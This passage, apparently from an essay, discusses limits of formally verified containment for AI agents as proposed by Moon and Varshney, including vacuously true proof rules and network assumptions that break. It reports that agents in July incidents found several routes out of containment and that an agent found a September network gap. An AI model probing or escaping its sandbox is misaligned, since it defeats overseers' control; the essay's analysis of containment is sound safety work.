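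A proof can also be valid without restricting anything. Moon and Varshney used AI to write their specifications and proofs, and one experiment produced a rule about a record that the modelled agent never filled in. The rule was true because it had nothing to apply to, and it passed all their automatic checks. Similarly, "every recorded message goes to an approved address" is true of a system that records no messages. Moon and Varshney propose an additional check for this, but someone at a company would still need to confirm that each rule covers the actions it is meant to restrict.

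Moon and Varshney argue that verified containment has a lasting advantage over methods that depend on the AI's behaviour, because the proof doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, but the assumption that no other route exists is more likely to fail as agents become more capable, because they get better at finding one. July's agents found several. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

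Still, a proof could reduce some of the repeated testing. OpenAI has to attack its sandbox again with each stronger model, whereas a proof about the network would remain valid for the next model as long as the network stayed the same. Networks rarely do for long, and OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes. If the formal model of the network included its settings, a computer could recheck the proof after each change, as seL4's engineers do, and reject a new setting that opened a path to the internet. That might have caught the September error before an agent did. It would not have helped on 27 June, when the alarm worked and staff let the run continue.
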